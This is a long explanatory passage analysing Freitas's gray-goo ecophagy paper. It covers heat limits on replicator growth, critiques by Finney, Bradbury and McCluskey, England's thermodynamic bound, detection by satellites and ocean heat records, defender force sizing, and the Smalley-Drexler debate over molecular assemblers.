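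| 373 K (100°C) | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 10³ s (17 minutes) | 10⁴ s (3 hours) | 10⁵ s (28 hours) | 10⁶ s (12 days) |

The times in the table range from seventeen minutes to about twenty months. The longest depends on both the 4°C ceiling and the 100 MJ/kg figure.

### Why growth stops being exponential

With a replication time of 100 seconds and a dissipated energy of 100 MJ/kg, each kilogram of replicators gives off a megawatt, about as much as 500 electric kettles. Their total heat output reaches the allowance for 300 K when they weigh about 50 million tonnes. That is 0.001 per cent of the biosphere's mass, so they would need about 17 more doublings to consume the rest.

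From that point the total heat output cannot rise, so the total rate of building cannot rise either. At 300 K the limit is about 520,000 tonnes of new replicators a second, so the population grows linearly. Each time it doubles, twice as many machines share the same heat limit, so each has to work at half the speed and the next doubling takes twice as long.

If the last doubling takes t_last, the one before it takes half as long, the one before that a quarter as long, and so on, so the total time spent at the limit is about 2 × t_last. For 300 K and 100 MJ/kg, this is 2 × 10⁷ seconds, which Freitas gives as about seven months.

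The same balance applies to a single field. If replicators released the 100 megajoules in the living matter on a typical square metre in 100 seconds, the ground would have to reach about 2,000 K to radiate the heat away. For the ground to stay below the boiling point of water, the conversion would have to take about a day and a half, or somewhat less if wind carried off part of the heat. So even a small outbreak could not keep replicating every 100 seconds until its food ran out.

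### Checking the twenty months

Freitas's two best-known results, twenty months and seven months, are not directly comparable, because the seven months cover all the time spent at the heat limit and the twenty months, his figure for the 4°C case, cover only the last doubling. Counted the same way as the seven months, the 4°C case would take more than three years.

However, Freitas also overstated the heat of the last doubling. He described it as the conversion of the remaining half of the biosphere, but he multiplied the energy dissipated per unit mass by the mass of the whole biosphere. If 5 × 10²³ joules is the heat of the entire conversion, the whole process takes 19 months at 285 K and a little under four months at 300 K.

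The figure of 5 × 10²³ joules is too high. Later in the same section, Freitas estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, based on about 19 MJ/kg for living matter that resembles wood. Replicators powered by living matter cannot release five times the energy it contains. Dividing 10²³ joules by the 4°C allowance of 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts, which Freitas did not do, gives 10⁷ seconds, or roughly four months.

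Replicators could also collect sunlight to build more machines than their food alone would allow. This would not raise the total heat, because Freitas's equation already counts all the sunlight that reaches the Earth as heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* explains that only energy from sources other than incoming sunlight adds new heat. Coal is one such source, but replicators could burn little of it underground.

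A calculation from the mass of the replicators gives the same answer. The carbon in living things is enough for only about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators, and building them at 100 MJ/kg would release 1.2 × 10²³ joules. The larger figure would be right only if all living matter, including its water, were converted to replicators kilogram for kilogram.

Another rough estimate by Freitas also points to months rather than years. He imagined a thin layer of replicators covering the world's foliage beneath a centimetre of still air, which conducts heat badly. If the replicators released 10²³ joules over six months, the bottom of the air layer would be about 4°C warmer than the top.

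Other corrections would change the four-month estimate. The more recent census of the Earth's biomass found about half as much carbon as Freitas assumed, which would cut the time to about two months. Freitas notes that a more realistic emissivity of 0.69 would lengthen the last doubling by about 40 per cent, which would turn four months into five or six. But putting 0.69 into his equation without changing the sunlight gives an Earth at 306 K, or 33°C, before replicators add any heat. The model is too crude for corrections of this size, and "a few months" is about as precise an estimate as it allows.

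### Finney's objection

Finney argued in his May 2000 message that the twenty-month case made no sense, because it assumes replicators that slow down so that nobody notices the warming. People would still notice the replicators destroying a city such as New York.

Finney also questioned the figure of 100 MJ/kg. Drexler's estimate was for systems "where low energy dissipation is not a primary design objective", but low heat output would be a main objective for a replicator built to hide. Finney pointed out that plants already manage 38 MJ/kg, according to Freitas's paper, and that Drexler and Merkle thought 0.1 MJ/kg possible in theory. At 10 MJ/kg, which Finney called "modestly better than the biosphere", the seven months would fall to about three weeks. With the carbon limit of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, the same calculation gives less than three days.

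The comparison with plants is loose. Freitas obtained 38 MJ/kg by dividing the energy plants take in by the carbon they fix, so the figure includes energy that stays in the plant and does not measure the heat released per kilogram built. Other figures for building things from molecules have similar problems. Freitas and Merkle estimate that *Escherichia coli* consumes about three times its own weight in glucose to copy itself, or 48 MJ/kg. They also estimate the energy a molecular machine would need to place one carbon atom if it wasted a whole bond's worth of energy on every bond. Dividing that by the mass of a carbon atom gives about 56 MJ/kg.

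| Process | Energy (MJ/kg) | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly reversible assembly, in theory | 0.1 | Heat per kilogram of product |
| Plant growth | 38 | Energy taken in per kilogram of carbon |
| *Escherichia coli* growing on glucose | 48 | Energy consumed per kilogram of cell |
| One bond's energy lost for every bond made | 56 | Heat per kilogram of carbon placed |
| Drexler's typical estimate | 100 | Heat per kilogram of product |
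| Freitas and Merkle's own assembler design | 3,800 to 15,000 | Energy supplied per kilogram of machine |

The first-generation assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed could not live off the biosphere. It would need 3,800 MJ for every kilogram of machine it built, which is the energy from burning about 200 kilograms of wood. It is designed to run instead on sound waves that its operators send through the surrounding liquid. The theoretical best case is 0.1 MJ/kg, so a working replicator might need far more energy than the theory allows for.

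Robert Bradbury (2000) replied to Finney the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve. He also thought that a machine must run more slowly to save energy. A machine wastes less energy when it works in small, nearly reversible steps, and such steps are slow. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast.

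That is a fair point about a replicator at the start of an outbreak, but it matters much less once the population reaches the heat limit, when the replicators have to slow down anyway. At 300 K and 10 MJ/kg, the last doubling takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, which is long enough to use slow chemistry. A designer could give replicators a fast method for the early stage and an efficient one for later, though this would make an already complicated machine more complicated.

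Freitas has a stronger reply in the paper itself. He thinks a replicator that eats everything would probably waste a lot of energy, because it would need machinery to break down a great variety of molecules. Some evidence from biology supports him. *Thermodynamic dissipation constrains metabolic versatility of unicellular growth* (Cossetto, Rodenfels and Sartori, 2025) combined decades of experiments on microbes that live on chemical energy and found that the energy dissipated per unit of new biomass is largely the same across different kinds of metabolism and branches of life. If evolution has not produced microbes that grow with far less waste, engineers may find it difficult too. But microbes gain little by giving off less heat, so evolution may never have favored it.

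### England's lower bound

Physics might set limits on all replicators, including ones unlike living cells. In *Statistical physics of self-replication*, the physicist Jeremy England (2013) derived a lower bound on the heat that a self-replicator releases.

His argument starts from the fact that the laws governing molecules work equally well forwards and backwards. If a process releases a lot of heat, it is very unlikely to run in reverse, because the heat would have to flow back at just the right moment. England turned this around. If a process is very unlikely to run in reverse, it must release a lot of heat or create a lot of disorder in some other way. As an inequality,

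Q / kT + ΔS ≥ ln(1/p)

where Q is the average heat released, kT is the typical energy of molecular jostling at temperature T, ΔS is the change in disorder inside the system, and p is the probability that the process undoes itself in the time it took to happen.

To find the minimum heat a dividing bacterium must release, England had to estimate the chance that one of two new cells would fall apart into the food that made it. He based the estimate on the bonds that hold proteins together. An *Escherichia coli* cell has about 1.6 billion of them, and one bond typically takes about 600 years to break by itself. All of them breaking during a 20-minute division is so unlikely that the minimum is surprisingly high. In the 2012 preprint, the cell's actual heat output was less than three times the minimum. In the published version, as MIT News reported, it was a little less than six times the minimum.

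In a rich broth, England's cell releases about 220 kT for each protein bond, and the preprint assumes a dry mass of 0.3 trillionths of a gram. That implies about 5 MJ/kg of heat, with a minimum between roughly 1 and 2 MJ/kg. So a real self-replicator that copies itself in 20 minutes releases about a twentieth of the heat per kilogram that Freitas assumed. This weakens Bradbury's claim that a replicator cannot be both efficient and fast, and makes Finney's 10 MJ/kg seem more plausible.

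The bacterium has an easier job, though, because the broth supplies nearly ready-made building blocks that the cell only has to join. This partly explains why the 5 MJ/kg is so far below the 48 MJ/kg for growth on glucose, a figure that also includes energy that stays in the new cell. A machine that turned leaves into diamond would have to do much more chemistry per kilogram.

England's bound seems to offer some reassurance about tough replicators, because the more durable a copy is, the more heat must be released in making it. England calculated that a small RNA replicator that doubles every hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and its reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts much longer, so it would have to release at least 16 and could not copy itself by that reaction at that speed. A machine made of diamond would be far more durable than either.

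Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argued that the bound does not hold in general. The probability in England's inequality is the chance that a copy turns back into exactly the materials that made it. But replicators usually break down by a different route. For example, RNA reacts with water and leaves waste molecules, and the speed of that reaction cannot be used to infer how fast the copying reaction would run backwards. Under some conditions the reverse of copying has removed one unit of RNA a minute, whereas the breakdown that England used takes years.

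England's bound is almost meaningless for the bacterium when calculated from the observed death rate. About one *Escherichia coli* cell in 2,000 dies per generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6 kT, less than the energy a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP. The cell actually dissipates about 50 billion times that minimum.

Kolchinsky uses the same framework as England and objects only to what England concluded from it about rates of growth and decay. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived the underlying relation between heat and irreversibility from different assumptions and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas.

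The second law of thermodynamics rules out a replicator that produces no waste heat, but it allows far less than 100 MJ/kg. England's estimate for a bacterium does not rule out Drexler's 0.1 MJ/kg. A machine working in nearly reversible steps could take its product apart almost as easily as it put it together, so we could not infer the heat released from the product's durability. Whether anyone could build such a machine is an engineering question, and nobody has shown how to do it.

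### What the limit does not prevent

The top speed at which replicators could convert the biosphere depends on how much energy the conversion dissipates as heat and how hot the Earth is allowed to get. Freitas's slow conversion requires a low maximum temperature, but replicators not designed to avoid detection would not need to keep the Earth cool.

Freitas considered how hot replicators could run. Sapphire softens at about 2,070 K and diamond burns in air at 870 to 1,070 K, but the replicators' food could not withstand such heat. Wood and paper can catch fire at about 500 K, and glucose starts to break down at 433 K. Water boils at 373 K, so that is a sensible ceiling for replicators that need liquid water to digest their food. At that temperature and 100 MJ/kg, Freitas's table gives 12 days for the last doubling. With 10²³ joules as the total heat, the whole conversion takes about three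 days. The heat limit rules out the two-hour conversion but is consistent with the "matter of days" in Drexler's original warning.

Finney described such a case in a later message, which Bradbury quoted in his reply. Replicators spread over a vast number of sites would grow until the planet reached 100°C, then slow down to avoid burning their food. By then the heat would have killed all life. Another message in the exchange estimated that the replicators' power would rise from the 4°C level to the 100°C level in about ten minutes. That is about right for replicators that double every 100 seconds, because the power has to rise only 37-fold, which takes a little over five doublings.

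The temperature could not rise that quickly. The whole 10²³ joules from burning the biosphere would warm the atmosphere by only about 19°C if spread evenly through it, too little to bring all the air to the boiling point of water. The same heat would warm the oceans by about a hundredth of a degree. But the heat would start out in the leaves and soil where the replicators were feeding, and about 2 per cent of it would be enough to bring all living matter to the boiling point, provided it stayed there. How much the heat limit slows the replicators therefore depends on how fast wind and water carry the heat away, which Freitas left for others to study in detail.

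Bradbury objected that replicators could not grow at the same speed everywhere, since deserts, polar regions and the sea floor hold too little food. He is right that the table's global averages hide large differences, but these differences would not protect the forests, where most living matter is.

Replicators released at a single site would have to spread on the wind, which takes about a month at best. If the total heat is 10²³ joules, heat would slow such an outbreak more than distance only if the replicators kept the Earth's warming below about 14°C. Freitas's claim that heat is the tighter limit would therefore not hold for a single-site accident that caused more warming than this.

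Peter McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested ways replicators could get around the limit even if they kept the Earth from getting very hot. They could do the chemistry that needs water first and the hotter work later, and pump heat from the edge of the spreading patch back into the area they had already stripped. These methods would save the replicators some time, though he did not work out how much.

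His third suggestion is more serious, because it separates killing from conversion. Replicators could turn 10 per cent of the living matter they reached into copies of themselves, chop up the rest and store it in a "stomach" to digest later. McCluskey estimated that destruction would then spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's analysis suggests. With a total heat of 10²³ joules and a warming of 4°C, it would take about 12 days instead of four months. Freitas calculated the heat released by turning a forest into machines. McCluskey argued that finding out how fast replicators could kill the forest would require calculating the minimum energy needed to disable living matter and to build the machines that do it.

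## Whether the replicators could be detected and stopped in time

The speed of a conversion matters mainly because it determines how long people would have to respond. Freitas concluded that all the scenarios he examined "appear to permit early detection by vigilant monitoring", after which defenders could act. Fast replicators would give off heat that satellites could detect. Replicators slow enough to stay cool would need many years. In that time, people could find them by sampling soil, air and water, and plants could partly grow back.

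This reasoning works best for fast replicators feeding on vegetation. At 100 MJ/kg, a tonne of replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds would give off a gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces. The satellites that map wildfires by their infrared glow would detect this heat, but the outbreak might look like a wildfire, and there would be little time to check. Surrounded by food, a tonne of replicators would need only about half an hour to reach 50 million tonnes, the mass at which the heat limit begins to apply for an Earth at 300 K. Crowding and distance would add to that time.

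Freitas also worked out three cases in which replicators would first grow on something other than living matter and attack life later.

### Replicators on the seabed

The seabed along the edges of the continents holds 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of carbon in methane, roughly ten to twenty times the carbon in all living things. Freitas used the name "gray plankton" for machines that would live on this methane and on the carbon dioxide dissolved in seawater. They could multiply on the sea floor and then come ashore in large numbers.

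These machines would have trouble getting enough energy. Combining methane with carbon dioxide to make carbon and water releases only 0.5 MJ per kilogram of carbon. If building each kilogram of machine takes 100 MJ, a machine would have to process about 200 kilograms of carbon for every kilogram it built. Freitas suggested that the machines might bring oxygen down from the surface in tiny pressurised tanks to burn the methane instead.

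To estimate when people would notice, he assumed that instruments could pick out a temperature difference of 1°C across the bottom 100 metres of water. Heat passes through still water at a rate of

I = K × ΔT / L

where K is the conductivity of seawater (0.5 watts per metre per degree), ΔT is the temperature difference and L is the depth. This gives 0.005 watts per square metre, or about 2 × 10¹² watts over the whole sea floor. Replicators with a replication time of 1,000 seconds would give off that much heat when they weighed about 2 × 10⁷ kilograms, or 20,000 tonnes. They would have used less than a billionth of the carbon available to them.

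That threshold is too low, as another figure in Freitas's paper shows. The Earth's internal heat already flows out at about 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times the signal he hoped to detect. In still water, this flow would make the bottom 10°C warmer than the water 100 metres above it, but moving water prevents this by carrying the heat away. Replicators spread over the whole sea floor would have to weigh at least ten times as much as Freitas calculated, and probably far more, before thermometers could detect them.

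Since growth is exponential, a detection threshold ten times higher shortens the warning by less than 40 minutes, but the warning is short in any case. A population of 20,000 tonnes with a replication time of 1,000 seconds would need only about five hours to grow to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, the most that the carbon in living things could supply. The sea would absorb the waste heat, so the heat limit would hardly slow the outbreak, but distance would slow it a great deal. Water near the sea floor usually moves at a few centimetres a second, and at five centimetres a second a drifting machine would take more than twelve years to reach the other side of the globe. A seabed outbreak would therefore start out dense and local, so it would be easy to miss unless there were instruments nearby, which could easily detect it.

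Freitas's other method is to take samples and count the machines in them. At his threshold, each square metre of sea floor would carry about 20 million machines, each a thousandth of a millimetre across. In the lowest millimetre of water, they would be about as numerous as natural cells of that size or larger. If the machines spent much of their time higher up, natural cells would outnumber them by many orders of magnitude and the search would be much harder.

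### Replicators in the air

The airborne machines, which Freitas called "gray dust" or "aerovores", would leave less time to respond. They would take carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen from the air and run on sunlight. Carbon is the scarcest of the four in air, so a machine could copy itself only as fast as it could collect carbon dioxide. A machine with a radius of 1,000 nanometres would need about 12,300 seconds to collect enough, and about as long to gather enough sunlight. Smaller machines would copy themselves faster because they have more surface area for their weight, but ultraviolet light would soon break an unshielded one. Freitas gave his machine a graphite coat, which brought its radius to 275 nanometres and its replication time to about 2,750 seconds.

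He then asked how long a single machine's descendants would take to block out the Sun. He counted the light as fully blocked when the machines' combined cross-section equalled the surface of the Earth, which takes about 370 million tonnes of machines. They would reach 1 per cent of this mass after 1.85 days, when Freitas thought instruments could detect the dimming, and the full mass after 2.0 days. The interval between the two is 2,750 seconds multiplied by the natural logarithm of 100, or about three and a half hours.

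After that, each new machine would shade another, so the population would grow linearly. Freitas called this the "opacity brake". At a constant 140,000 tonnes a second, the machines would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon in the air. He argued that defenders could catch up during this stage.

Some details make the scenario slower or milder than it looks. Machines scattered at random would overlap, so even if their total cross-section equalled the Earth's surface area, about 37 per cent of direct sunlight would still get through. Most plants could also survive a few dark days. The two-day figure assumes the machines are already everywhere. By the formula for spreading on the wind, they would need at least 170 well-spaced release sites to cover the world in two days.

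People might also detect the dust sooner by counting particles. Dust monitors in computer-chip factories can register about ten particles in a cubic metre of air, and Freitas thought better ones might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of their full number. That would lengthen the warning time from three and a half hours to about fourteen. But the monitors would have to pick out about five machines from the 20 million dust particles in each cubic metre of quiet country air.

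For the clean-up, Freitas proposed nanorobots that cannot copy themselves, each towing a piece of extremely fine net. About 88,000 tonnes of them, released from a million sites, could cover the Earth and sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The sky would darken well before the first sweep ended. A 15-minute sweep would need 10,000 times as much net, or about 44 million tonnes.

A sweep that missed some machines would only delay the problem, so defenders would need to keep sweeping until they had found practically every one. Freitas estimated that the breathing tubes of the world's insects could hold about 10¹⁶ machines when the dust blocked 1 per cent of sunlight, so he wanted insects and birds passing through the net to be inspected or quarantined. If those machines got back into the air, they could restore the 1 per cent dimming in about 16 hours.

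### Replicators on bare rock

Freitas's "gray lichen" machines would use the silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen in rock instead of carbon. Rock would supply too little energy, so they would have to run on sunlight.

Freitas assumed that solar-powered replicators made of minerals covered all the land and turned 30 per cent of the visible light into useful energy for eight hours a day. This would supply 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, enough to build about 60,000 tonnes of replicators a second at 100 MJ/kg. At that rate, they would take about 2.6 years to equal the mass of everything alive on land, converting roughly the top centimetre of the ground in the process. Freitas thought that regular soil sampling would almost certainly find them much earlier, because they should look quite different from microbes and grains of rock.

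The 2.6-year figure overstates the time available to save the plants, because the calculation starts with machines already covering all the land and catching the sunlight that plants need to live. A layer of machines a thousandth of a millimetre thick over all the land would weigh about 300 million tonnes, and the same sunlight could supply the energy to build it in about an hour and a half. The main delay would be the machines' spread across the land, and Freitas did not calculate how long that would take in this case.

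### What climate instruments could notice now

Scientists can now detect extra heat before it warms the Earth by 4°C, the threshold that Freitas chose in 2000. Sunlight brings the Earth an average of about 340 watts per square metre, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Ocean Heat Reveals Earth's Energy Imbalance* (2026). In a stable climate, the same amount leaves as reflected sunlight and heat. Less now leaves than arrives, and the difference is the Earth's energy imbalance. *Observational Assessment of Changes in Earth's Energy Imbalance Since 2000* puts it at 0.5 ± 0.2 watts per square metre in the first decade of this century and 1.0 ± 0.2 in the past decade. Most of the extra heat goes into the ocean, which has taken up about eighteen times as much energy as people use each year for the past two decades, according to WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026).

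Greenhouse gases are the main cause of this imbalance, so anyone looking for replicators would have to find a small additional source of heat. They could compare the radiation entering and leaving the atmosphere, which NASA's CERES satellite instruments measure, with the rate of ocean warming, which drifting floats measure. Replicators would release energy that plants had stored, so their heat would not arrive from space. The Earth would therefore gain more heat than the satellites measured, and the difference would equal the replicators' heat output.

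*Changes in Earth's Radiation Budget Since 2000 Observed by CERES* (Loeb, Shankar and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite and direct measurements of Earth's energy imbalance for climate research. From 2005 to 2023, the imbalance grew by 0.54 ± 0.28 watts per square metre per decade in the satellite record and by 0.46 ± 0.35 in the ocean and other direct measurements. The two trends differed by 0.08 ± 0.30, so an extra source of heat that grew by about 0.3 watts per square metre in a decade could fall within the margin of error.

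Over the whole Earth, 0.3 watts per square metre comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly eight times the power people use. The table shows how long replicators would take to consume the biosphere at different rates of heat output, if converting all of it releases 10²³ joules.

| Extra heat per square metre | Total output | Time to release 10²³ joules |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts (Freitas's 4°C case) | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W | 4 months |
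| 1 watt (about the size of the present imbalance) | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ W | 6 years |
| 0.3 watts (the margin between satellites and direct measurements) | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ W | 21 years |

Replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds would reach the lowest of these outputs when they weighed only about 150,000 tonnes. To stay hidden after that, they would have to grow linearly, as they would at the heat limit. The last doubling would take about ten years, and the whole conversion about twenty. The conversion would also take about twenty years if their output instead climbed from zero by 0.3 watts per square metre every decade. Replicators that had to hide their heat from modern measurements would therefore need about twenty years instead of four months.

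This method could not provide a quick warning, however. *Locally stationary Argo ocean heat content estimates* (2026) describes a drop in the ocean's heat uptake in 2015–16 that does not appear in the satellite record, and the two records start to agree better only when researchers average them over about three years. Replicators giving off an extra watt per square metre could eat half the biosphere in that time. Freitas's 4°C case would be obvious much sooner, since its heat output would be about twenty times Earth's present energy imbalance.

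A slow conversion of the biosphere would probably be detectable from its carbon dioxide before its heat. If replicators took twenty years to consume the biosphere, they would use about 55 billion tonnes of carbon a year, based on Freitas's estimate of its size. They would have to burn more than half of this for fuel, which would release more than twice as much carbon into the air each year as people do by burning fossil fuels. This rate of consumption, 5 per cent of the biosphere a year, is also within the range where Freitas thought plant growth might keep up.

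The satellite record may also become less reliable. Stockholm University's *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (2025) warned that NASA would soon retire the six CERES instruments and that only one replacement, Libera, was under construction, planned for launch in 2027. If Libera failed in the early 2030s, the record could break off. The absolute size of the imbalance also remains difficult to measure from space. *Modeling and Control for Distributed Measurements of the Earth's Energy Imbalance* (2026) models a group of spacecraft that could measure it more completely by covering the whole globe at all times of day.

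### How many defenders it would take

Freitas considered a deliberate attack harder to stop than any of these cases. An attacker who only wanted to destroy life could let replicators multiply quietly until there were enough of them, then have them stop copying and start killing. Freitas called these the "Build" and "Destroy" phases. He argued that during the first, if both sides had equally good technology, defenders would have three advantages:

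- They could make large numbers of defensive machines in advance and put them where they might be needed.
- Their machines would only have to fight, while the attackers' machines would have to copy themselves and hide or defend themselves at the same time.
- It takes less material, energy and time to wreck a complicated machine than to build one, just as a small bomb can destroy a large bomb factory.

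Once the killing began, only the advance preparation would still help fully. Freitas therefore wanted defenders to find the replicators while they were still multiplying, and he gave a condition for stopping their growth with defenders that cannot copy themselves:

M_def ≥ (t_d / τ) × M_rep

Here M_def and M_rep are the total masses of the defenders and the replicators, τ is the time a replicator takes to copy itself, and t_d is the time a defender takes to find and disable one replicator. If t_d is 10 seconds and τ is 100 seconds, defenders weighing a tenth as much as the replicators can hold the replicator population constant. Shrinking it would take a greater mass of defenders.

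The condition also gives the size of the force defenders would need against an outbreak that had reached the heat limit. That limit caps M_rep / τ, the rate at which the replicators build new machines. At 4°C of warming and 100 MJ/kg, the cap is about 100,000 tonnes a second. If each defender needed 10 seconds to disable a replicator, the defenders would have to weigh about a million tonnes in total and be in the right places. Freitas expected the defenders' waste heat to matter little, since disabling a machine should take much less energy than building one.

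When replicators are rare, most of t_d is spent searching for them. Freitas therefore estimated how many monitors it would take to watch all life except bacteria, which he put at about 3 × 10²⁶ cells. He assumed that a monitor would visit each cell about once a year for 100 seconds. Monitors would then have to check 10¹⁹ cells a second, which would take 10²¹ of them. They would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, or 0.1 per cent of the power people generated in 2000. If a milligram of replicators infested a redwood 30 metres tall, the monitors would find the first one in about a tenth of a second.

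The network would probably find an outbreak well before it reached a milligram. If monitors visit each cell once a year, a hidden replicator has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of being discovered in any 100 seconds. A population with a replication time of 100 seconds would typically grow to about 300,000 machines before a monitor met one of them. This would take about 20 minutes, and the machines would together weigh a few millionths of a gram if each were about a thousandth of a millimetre in radius. Even a small force could deal with that many. But the estimate leaves out bacteria, and replicators could grow in dead leaves and soil, where these monitors would not search.

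### Finney's objection to the strategy

Finney accepted much of Freitas's arithmetic but not his conclusion that defenders would have enough time. He argued that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy, although most people who had discussed grey goo thought the opposite. Detecting the replicators helps only if the means to stop them are nearby.

Wind could make an outbreak hard to stop even if it were detected. A wind of 10 metres a second could carry replicators 36 kilometres in an hour. If defenders took that long to respond, they might have to search up to about 4,000 square kilometres. Even with a complete network of thermal satellites, they would still need a way to clear the replicators from that area.

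Finney's other main point was that Freitas matched advanced defenders with primitive attackers. Freitas's monitors can enter every cell on Earth and recognise an intruder, while his replicators waste more energy than green plants do. Finney thought the monitoring network would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" before it was finished. Freitas assumed equal technology on both sides when he listed the defenders' advantages, but Finney's objection concerns the years between someone learning to build a replicator that can live outdoors and someone building a good enough defence.

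Finney also noticed that Freitas had reversed the usual argument that replicators have the advantage because they only have to destroy, while defenders have to keep things alive. In Freitas's version, the replicators have to survive and defenders can destroy them. That helps defenders in a place they are willing to burn or sterilise, but not in a forest or a person they are trying to save.

Freitas and Merkle later compared the response to an accident with firefighting, where people start with an extinguisher and call in fire engines and aircraft for larger fires. This partly answers Finney, because a crude replicator, such as the asphalt eater, might need only a crude defence. But they also quoted the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's warning that cleaning up even one outbreak would be expensive and might severely damage the area. The comparison also assumes that the defences already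 exist, and Finney's point was that they might not.

### Joy's objection to shields

Bill Joy, who wanted researchers to abandon the technology, thought the defence might be as bad as the threat. In a 2000 essay in *New Perspectives Quarterly*, he called a shield against global ecophagy "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it" (quoted in Freitas 2006, *Molecular Manufacturing*). In his magazine essay that spring, he had already warned that a shield might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world it was supposed to protect.

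By Freitas's numbers, monitors would examine 10¹⁹ cells a second. Even if they made only one mistake in a hundred billion, the error rate that Drexler gave for the best DNA copying, they would raise 100 million false alarms every second. If they killed one cell per alarm, they would kill only one cell in a hundred billion each year, but if each alarm brought a swarm of defenders, the damage could be enormous. In the redwood example, Freitas wrote only of a "prompt corrective response", which might mean removing a few cells or destroying the tree.

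Freitas and Merkle replied that blocking work on defences would not stop others from building weapons, which would then succeed because nobody could counter them. They also quoted Joy's 2003 remark that people should "give the good guys a head start" as an admission that he had been wrong. However, a person can want the good guys to be ahead without wanting a permanent swarm of machines in every living cell. Their reply gives a reason to have some defence, but it does not show that such a swarm would be safe.

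Keeping defenders in storage until someone raised an alarm might be safer. Defenders that cannot copy themselves, which Freitas preferred, could do only limited damage if they malfunctioned. But stored defenders cannot search for replicators, so they would arrive later than monitors already in place, and an outbreak would have more time to grow.

### The three policy recommendations

Freitas ended his paper with three recommendations:

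1. Countries should immediately agree to a moratorium on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant machines that can forage and copy themselves on their own. Work on living organisms and computer simulations could continue.
2. Geostationary satellites should continuously watch the Earth's surface in infrared light, to keep track of the amount of living matter and to find unexplained hot spots.
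3. Governments or other institutions should start a long-term research programme on countering replicators. It would simulate attacks and defences, study how to tell friendly machines from hostile ones, and eventually design defensive nanorobots. As the technology advanced, sampling of land, sea and air would be added where needed.

The moratorium would still have allowed people to develop molecular manufacturing. Freitas pointed to safer designs such as the "broadcast architecture", in which machines receive their instructions from outside and cannot keep copying themselves if the signal stops. Freitas and Merkle proposed the moratorium again in 2004 and compared it with how governments treat aircraft, from unregulated kites to ballistic missiles that only a few countries may own. They accepted that some people would break the rules, so they also wanted monitoring and defences in place beforehand.

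The satellites would help most against fast outbreaks, which produce strong local heat. Detecting slow ones would depend on changes in carbon dioxide, the disappearance of vegetation and the samples from the third recommendation. That recommendation also comes closest to answering Finney, because it covers research on how to stop replicators as well as how to find them. Freitas did not estimate how long the research would take or say whether people could finish it before somebody built the first dangerous machine.

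## Whether a machine that eats living matter could exist

Freitas's timetables and defences all concern a machine that nobody has shown how to build. Drexler's second premise, that replicators could feed on natural matter, requires molecular machinery that works and can feed itself outdoors. The chemist Richard Smalley denied that such machinery could work. The physicist Richard Jones thought it broke no physical law but would lose out to living things, which are already well adapted to that scale. Bacteria are the best evidence that replication outdoors is possible, since they already feed and copy themselves there.

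### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He was a leading supporter of nanotechnology and said that reading *Engines of Creation* had led him into the field. But in his 2001 *Scientific American* article, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", he wrote that Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would never arrive.

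Freitas and Merkle quote Smalley's two objections. The "fat fingers" problem is a lack of room. In an ordinary chemical reaction, five to fifteen atoms move together in a space no more than a nanometre on each side. Smalley reasoned that a machine would need a finger for each atom to control the reaction fully, and that so many fingers could not fit. A simple calculation supports him on this point. Even diamond, which packs atoms more tightly than almost any other material, has only about 176 atoms in a cubic nanometre, so fifteen fingers of ten atoms each would fill most of the space before the reacting molecules arrived. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atoms of the machine's hand would bond to the atom it was carrying, so the machine often could not release it in the right place.

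Freitas and Merkle replied that a reaction does not need a finger for each atom. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can fix one to a surface and bring the other to it on a single tip. The researchers Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that moves a very sharp needle over a surface. The ribosome avoids both problems because it joins amino acids in an exact order without gripping individual atoms. Some reactions will certainly fail because of stickiness, but Smalley's argument holds only if nearly all the useful ones do.

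These replies refute the general claim that controlled molecular assembly is impossible, but they do not show that it can be versatile. A ribosome makes only one class of product, and Ho and Lee used a large laboratory instrument to make one bond at a time.

### The argument over water

Drexler answered Smalley in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* and noted that Smalley also believed speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

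In his letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. He wrote that an assembler would guide reactive molecules into position, and that the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without fingers to hold them. He was right that such a machine would not need fingers, but *Engines of Creation* had described an arm that could add single atoms as well as small molecules, so Smalley had not invented the idea of atom-by-atom construction.

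Smalley took this as agreement that "Smalley fingers" would never work, and asked what the assembler would use instead. If it used something like an enzyme (a protein that holds molecules in position to react), he accepted that it could do precise chemistry. But he asked where the machine would get its enzymes, and whether it would have a living cell inside it, with water and nutrients. He also asked how it would choose the right enzyme, hold it correctly and notice when it was damaged. Enzymes work only in water, he argued, so they cannot make anything that water attacks. Life builds a vast range of things, but not silicon crystals, steel or aluminium.

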